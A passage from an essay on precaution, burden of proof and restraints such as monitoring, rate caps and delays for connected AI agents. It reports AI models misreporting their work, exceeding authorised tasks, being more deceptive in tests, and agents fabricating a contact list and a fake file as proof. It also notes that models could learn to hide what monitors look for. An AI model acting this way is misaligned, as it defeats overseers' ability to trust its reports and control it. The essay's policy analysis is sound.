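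Treating ruin as an infinite loss also brings back Sunstein's dilemma, since *not* releasing a technology may carry some chance of ruin too, and the calculation can't rank two infinite losses. Taleb and colleagues answer that nature has survived trillions of variations over three billion years, so the risk of leaving things alone is practically zero. This is a good answer for soil and wild plants, but a much weaker one for power grids, which are little more than a century old, and for hospitals, which keep changing their equipment and methods. If we treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss, the size of the risk matters again, and so do the benefits.

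#### Whether the risk repeats and stays the same

The 37% figure assumes that each release carries an independent 1% risk. But the 1% could instead be the chance that the technology is fatal every time it is released, with a 99% chance that it never is. The chance of surviving 100 releases would then be 99%. The figure also changes if the risk varies from one release to the next.

| Risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 releases |
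|---|---|
| 1% each time | 37% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth after each release | 90% |
| Starts at 1% and halves after each release | 98% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a fiftieth after each release | 4% |
| 1% chance that every release is fatal, otherwise none | 99% |

If the risk of ruin falls fast enough from one release to the next, ruin never becomes certain, however many releases there are. Nobody can learn from ruin after it happens, so developers would have to reduce the risk by studying smaller failures, as aircraft makers do. That works if the smaller failures have the same causes as ruin would. With AI the risk could also rise, since each new model can do more than the last and companies connect it to more systems. Even 100 releases without ruin wouldn't settle whether the risk is falling, because that record is compatible with a constant risk of about 3% per release.

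### Learning from mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to rule out mistakes in advance makes people less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, he wrote, "Without error there is no learning." Early models of any machine are unreliable, and they improve because people use them and find the faults. Wildavsky wrote that the steam engine would never have survived the standard that critics applied to nuclear power.

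Waiting to learn more can fail if everyone waits. Suppose ten insurers face the choice in the insurer example. One that runs the 5% trial can expect 57, while the others can watch and expect 59.5. Each would rather let another go first, but if they all wait, a year passes and nobody learns anything. Wildavsky makes the same point about technology, where a second generation can't learn from the first if nobody builds the first.

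Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they appear, with resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. Resilience depends on variety, so he wanted a country to draw on several sources of energy and said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's later book, describes the ideal as very many people making small forays into the unknown, so that when some fail, the rest find out why.

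This supports trials whose failures stay small and separate, but not a thousand companies connecting copies of one model to each other, because one mistake could then reach them all before anyone had learned from it. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm of this kind, though he thinks resilience is usually better. Taleb and colleagues say that progress comes from tinkering in which mistakes stay bounded. Both sides would let the insurer run its trial on the island, but they would disagree about how sure the insurer must be that the island is really separate.

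#### Knowledge comes late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different obstacle to learning from experience, which he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

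Option value can shrink over time, because a mistake that people could easily reverse in the first year may be irreversible by the fifth. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list some of the ways he suggested doing this, such as keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding large unrecoverable costs.

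Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that the certainty of unforeseen mistakes can't by itself justify the expense, since the mistakes may be rare or trivial. Suppose the insurer's agents might wrongly refuse treatments, and the insurer would find out only after a year. If it has kept its experienced staff, it can go back to the old method with a loss of 20. If it has dismissed them, the loss is 200. Keeping them costs 15, which is well worth it if the chance of the problem is 30%, because they then save the insurer 54 on average, but not if the chance is 3%, because they then save only 5.4.

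Croy is right that the insurer needs some ability to predict, but it doesn't need much. Keeping the staff pays for itself if the chance of the problem is above about 8%, and the insurer may be able to judge whether it is above 8% without knowing whether it is 15% or 40%.

### When delay can't be undone

The insurer's agents would approve treatments faster, so some patients may die waiting for approval during a year's delay. Those deaths are as irreversible as the leak. They belong in the 15 that the insurer loses by waiting, and if it has counted them properly, the calculation still stands. But someone who calls only the leak irreversible and treats the delay as a pause has left out those deaths. The OECD finds the same problem in climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions and can't easily reverse the warming if they wait.

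Taleb and colleagues respond to the case for golden rice, which is genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency among the poor. They argue that other remedies exist, such as adding the vitamin to ordinary food, and that an error with the rice could do far more harm than the rice could do good. The first argument works only for people whom the other remedies reach while the rice is delayed.

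The less acting now is worth, the longer it makes sense to wait. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay tends to shrink the benefits and sometimes eliminates the chance to act. If the insurer's gain keeps falling by 15% a year, it should be willing to wait up to 11 years for a definite answer, because connecting now is worth only 10. If the chance of a leak were 10% instead of 30%, connecting now would be worth 70, and the insurer should wait one year but not two.

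These totals also don't show who is harmed. The patients whose records might leak are mostly healthy, while those harmed by the delay are already ill. Wildavsky similarly complained that the extra cost of avoiding nuclear power would fall hardest on poor people, who most needed cheap energy.

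## Which forms of restraint follow, and who has to show what

The insurer could connect its agents to the hospitals' agents with safeguards. It could have staff watch the traffic, delay each message by an hour, or let the agents approve only routine treatments such as physiotherapy. A government could go much further and forbid companies to build certain models. The table lists the main kinds of restraint, roughly from mildest to most severe.

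| Restraint | What someone has to know to justify it | Cost | New failure it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What trouble looks like, soon enough to act | Staff time and computing | False alarms, or reviewers who approve everything |
| Decoupling | How much traffic is normal, and every route around the barrier | Slower service | Backlogs, or agents acting on old information |
| Staged release | That each stage resembles the next | Later benefits | False confidence after a quiet trial |
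| Limits on where a system may act | Which uses could do severe harm | Less flexible agents | People move the work to tools that nobody supervises |
| Not deploying | That the expected harm exceeds the benefits | All the benefits of use | The old system's faults continue |
| Not building | That building is itself dangerous, or that nobody could contain the result | All the benefits, including what research would teach | Less careful developers take over |

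Monitoring only helps if somebody recognises trouble. Reid and colleagues warn in their August 2026 framework of controls for multi-agent systems that people who review too many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest limiting each reviewer's load and adding known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors on a quiet day and 5 on a busy one, the company knows it has to slow its agents down on busy days. Developers also have to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, or models may learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

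Many companies already limit where their agents can act. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, banks, insurers and start-ups, and found that agents dealing with the public mostly do narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents. Often only one agent is active at a time. Such a limit can fail even if the company changes nothing, because customers may start sending their own AI agents, and a system that was tested with human users then becomes a group of interacting agents.

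### Why decoupling needs the least foresight

Suppose a hospital database holds two million patients' records and releases at most 200 an hour to the insurer's agents. If staff stop a leak within five hours of its start, it can expose at most 1,000 records. That maximum is the same whether the cause is a forged request, a misread instruction or something nobody has imagined, because it depends only on the limit and the response time. To set the limit, the insurer has to know how many records its agents normally need, which it can find in last month's logs.

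An hourly limit does little about a leak that nobody notices. At 200 an hour, the agents could release about 1.75 million records in a year. The insurer could therefore also make the database stop after every 10,000 records until an employee has checked who received them. If the agents normally need 100 an hour, the employee would have to do this about every four days.

Delays also work against causes that nobody has listed. In the earlier example, staff took 35 minutes to stop a misbehaving agent, and each such agent led an average of 1.05 others to copy it. If a delay cuts the agents' contacts from six an hour to four, the average falls to 0.7 and the misbehaviour dies out, whatever kind it is.

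Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays for markets in which AI agents shop for customers. One seller's small price cut might attract thousands of agents at once, the seller might then raise its price, and the agents might all move to the next seller. A delay gives people time to respond, but it can make the swings worse if agents act on hour-old prices and keep rushing to a seller that is no longer cheap.

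A circuit breaker, which stops activity when some measure crosses a threshold, can backfire too. In January 2016 China introduced one that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It ended trading early on two of its first four days. Regulators then suspended it, explaining that investors had hurried to sell before the halt. For agents that draw on a shared resource, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the thresholds secret so that the agents can't exploit them.

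Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If there were three equally likely wrong answers, they would agree by chance only a third of the time. They also describe an experiment called AI Village, in which an OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts. An Anthropic model then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

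Setting limits on volume and exposure requires less knowledge of what will go wrong than any of the other restraints, but someone still has to choose which loss to limit and find every way around the cap.

Someone also needs the authority to impose these restraints. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator on the open internet can stop a cascade that crosses several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

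### What Perrow would abandon

Some systems can be decoupled only after engineers develop the means, as Perrow notes of air traffic control in *Accidents, Normal*. He saw no such remedy for other systems. In the last chapter of his 1984 book, he sorted technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how much the alternatives would cost.

| Perrow's advice | Technologies | His reason |
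|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | The inevitable risks outweigh any reasonable benefit |
| Restrict | Some marine transport, DNA research and production | People need them or stand to gain a lot, but could take much less risk |
| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, aircraft, mining, fossil-fuel power plants, cars | They partly correct themselves, and modest effort would make them safer |

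Perrow put chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear plants in the same cell of his earlier chart, as complex and tightly coupled systems, but he wanted to abandon only the nuclear plants. Even Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, did not think the certainty of unforeseen accidents was enough to reject a technology. His decision also depended on how large the accidents would be and what people would use instead.

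That judgement can be wrong. Perrow tolerated fossil-fuel power plants, but their ordinary pollution has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have. The judgement can also change as people come to depend on a technology. Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* quotes a passage in which Perrow separates technologies that society should abandon from others that "we cannot abandon" because of what people have built.

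By these criteria, a refund agent that can spend only what is in one small account is tolerable. Agents that trade on a power grid seem to need restriction, at least until engineers know whether they could cause a worse blackout than could happen without them. Anyone who argues for abandoning a system would have to show that its accidents could be catastrophic, that no practical barrier would contain them, and that people could manage without it.

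### Burden of proof

A burden-of-proof rule settles who has to produce evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if nobody can produce it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and if it can't, the defendant goes free. In a civil case, the party making a claim usually has to show only that it is more likely true than not. The criminal standard is higher because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

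A regulator can set a standard for AI systems by comparing the costs of its possible mistakes. Suppose blocking a safe connection would cost 10 and allowing a dangerous one would cost 190. Allowing the connection then has the higher expected value only if it is more than 95% likely to be safe, because at 95% the expected costs of the two choices are equal (0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190). If an insurer caps the possible loss at 10, the threshold falls to 50%, which reduces how much anyone has to prove.

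Often, though, no available evidence meets the standard. Suppose the regulator would tolerate one leak in 10 million exchanges, and the insurer has run 100,000 test exchanges without a leak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 300 times the tolerated rate, so the insurer would fail if it had to prove the connection safe.

Now suppose the regulator has to prove that the connection is dangerous. If the true rate is one leak in a million, ten times the tolerable rate, the tests would still have had about a 90% chance of finding no leak, so the regulator would usually have no evidence of danger. The system would then be allowed, although the same clean record would have kept it out if the insurer had the burden of proof.

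Accepting only numbers as evidence makes things worse. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, contrasts regulators who consider only risks they can calculate with those who also accept imprecise judgements reached through discussion among the people concerned. Under the first approach, whoever has the burden of proof loses if nobody can calculate the risk. Budish prefers the second approach for AI, while accepting that it makes regulation less predictable.

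A more workable rule would require each side to show only what it can. The insurer can show that the database blocks the 201st request in an hour, that staff notice planted leaks, and that they can cut the connection quickly. It should have to show these things because it controls the system and holds the logs. A regulator that had to prove danger without access to the logs would depend on the company it was investigating.

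Critics who want a stricter limit can then name a specific route around the cap, or a specific loss it doesn't cover, and the insurer should have to test for it. If the insurer can't limit the loss, it should again have to show that it meets the 95% standard before it connects.

The evidence should also come from conditions like those in which the system will run. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

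### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

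OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, so OpenAI lost an improvement by shelving it.

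OpenAI withheld the model because it had found particular faults, compared them with an earlier model's behaviour and judged them too serious for release. The decision therefore doesn't support withholding a model just because nobody can predict its harms. Such faults matter more when agents are connected, since an agent that misreports its work misleads every other agent that relies on the report. The decision also shows a weakness of voluntary standards, because OpenAI set the threshold for release, ran the tests and judged the result.

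An earlier decision was closer to precaution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to add isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also began requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The evidence was incomplete, but it concerned a specific ability, and the company had just seen what agents could do with that ability.

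#### Slowing down alone or together

A company that slows down alone may lose ground. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing no matter what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped.

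Delay also costs developers money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that preparing for a later intervention is different from calling for one now.

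Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would favour their own companies and of being naive about China. They also said the companies could stop on their own, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop briefly, but a long pause is much harder if rivals continue.

Preparing for a slowdown requires less evidence than starting one, because it keeps the option open without delaying anyone's work in the meantime. But the preparations would be of little use without agreement on what evidence should trigger a slowdown. If governments wait for proof of danger, they may never start one, and they may never end one if they demand proof of safety first.

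### Two laws with different burdens

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The power to evaluate models eases the problem of proof, because the Commission can gather its own evidence instead of relying on what a company chooses to publish.

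The Commission's 2021 draft, which Budish describes, listed factors for deciding whether to add a use of AI to the Act's high-risk group, including whether a system had already caused harm, how many people it might affect and how far they could reverse the outcome. These factors concern the size and permanence of the harm and the evidence for it, so a system would not become high-risk merely by being unpredictable.

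The Act may not apply to the early stages of development. In October The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers companies' internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened during such a test.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

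A ban on building needs more justification than a limit on use, because it gives up all the system's benefits and the chance to learn from it. The best argument for a ban is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* that the danger of a model taking unauthorised action applies to internal development too. But developers can also respond with isolation and monitoring, so supporters of a ban have to show that these would fail, or that a single failure would be intolerable.

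Many supporters do rely on more than unpredictability, arguing that people could permanently lose control of AI that improves itself. Sanders cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. If that estimate is even roughly right, very strong measures are justified. But it is one expert's judgement about an event with no precedent, so nobody can check it against a record of past cases.

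Opponents of a ban say it could also cause deaths. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that AI able to design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against all such viruses. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the possible harms. It is a weaker argument against a narrow ban, because scientists might be able to develop the vaccine with specialised tools that the ban would allow.

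### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should usually try something less drastic first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. They accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for it, especially when a less restrictive measure would work.

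Their alternative is resilience, which Wildavsky also preferred to preventing every danger in advance. Automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding flaws in software. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but defenders used them to repair their own systems, and governments did not need to ban them. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attackers used AI.

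Resilience shares the main advantage of decoupling, because it can limit damage from causes nobody has listed. The two often go together. For example, a hospital that can still order drugs by telephone depends less on its purchasing agent and can recover faster if the agent fails.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments can keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but later lifted many of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If a country stops its own developers, others may build the same models with less care, and the country may lose its influence over how they do it.

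This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. A company achieves little by withholding a hacking model if attackers can download a similar one. But an insurer that limits how many records its agents can fetch protects patients from those agents' mistakes, whatever models exist elsewhere. The insurer may still lose customers to faster competitors. Reid and colleagues see the same problem when agents share a limited resource, because others soon take whatever a company leaves by holding its agents back. They therefore recommend rules that bind everyone.

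Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing down can gain valuable time. They object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The victims of such resistance are hard to see because nobody can name the people the cars would have saved. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central.

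Resilience is neglected for reasons that won't disappear by themselves. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha explains that everyone shares the benefits of resilience while a few organisations bear most of the cost, so they invest too little. Mengesha also finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how organisations would respond together if it failed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires competent, coordinated government, which the United States often lacks.

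Resilience also can't replace prevention when recovery is impossible. A hospital can restore its ordering system from a backup, but it can't make leaked medical records private again. Limits on how many records an agent can reach therefore have to be in place before its first mistake.
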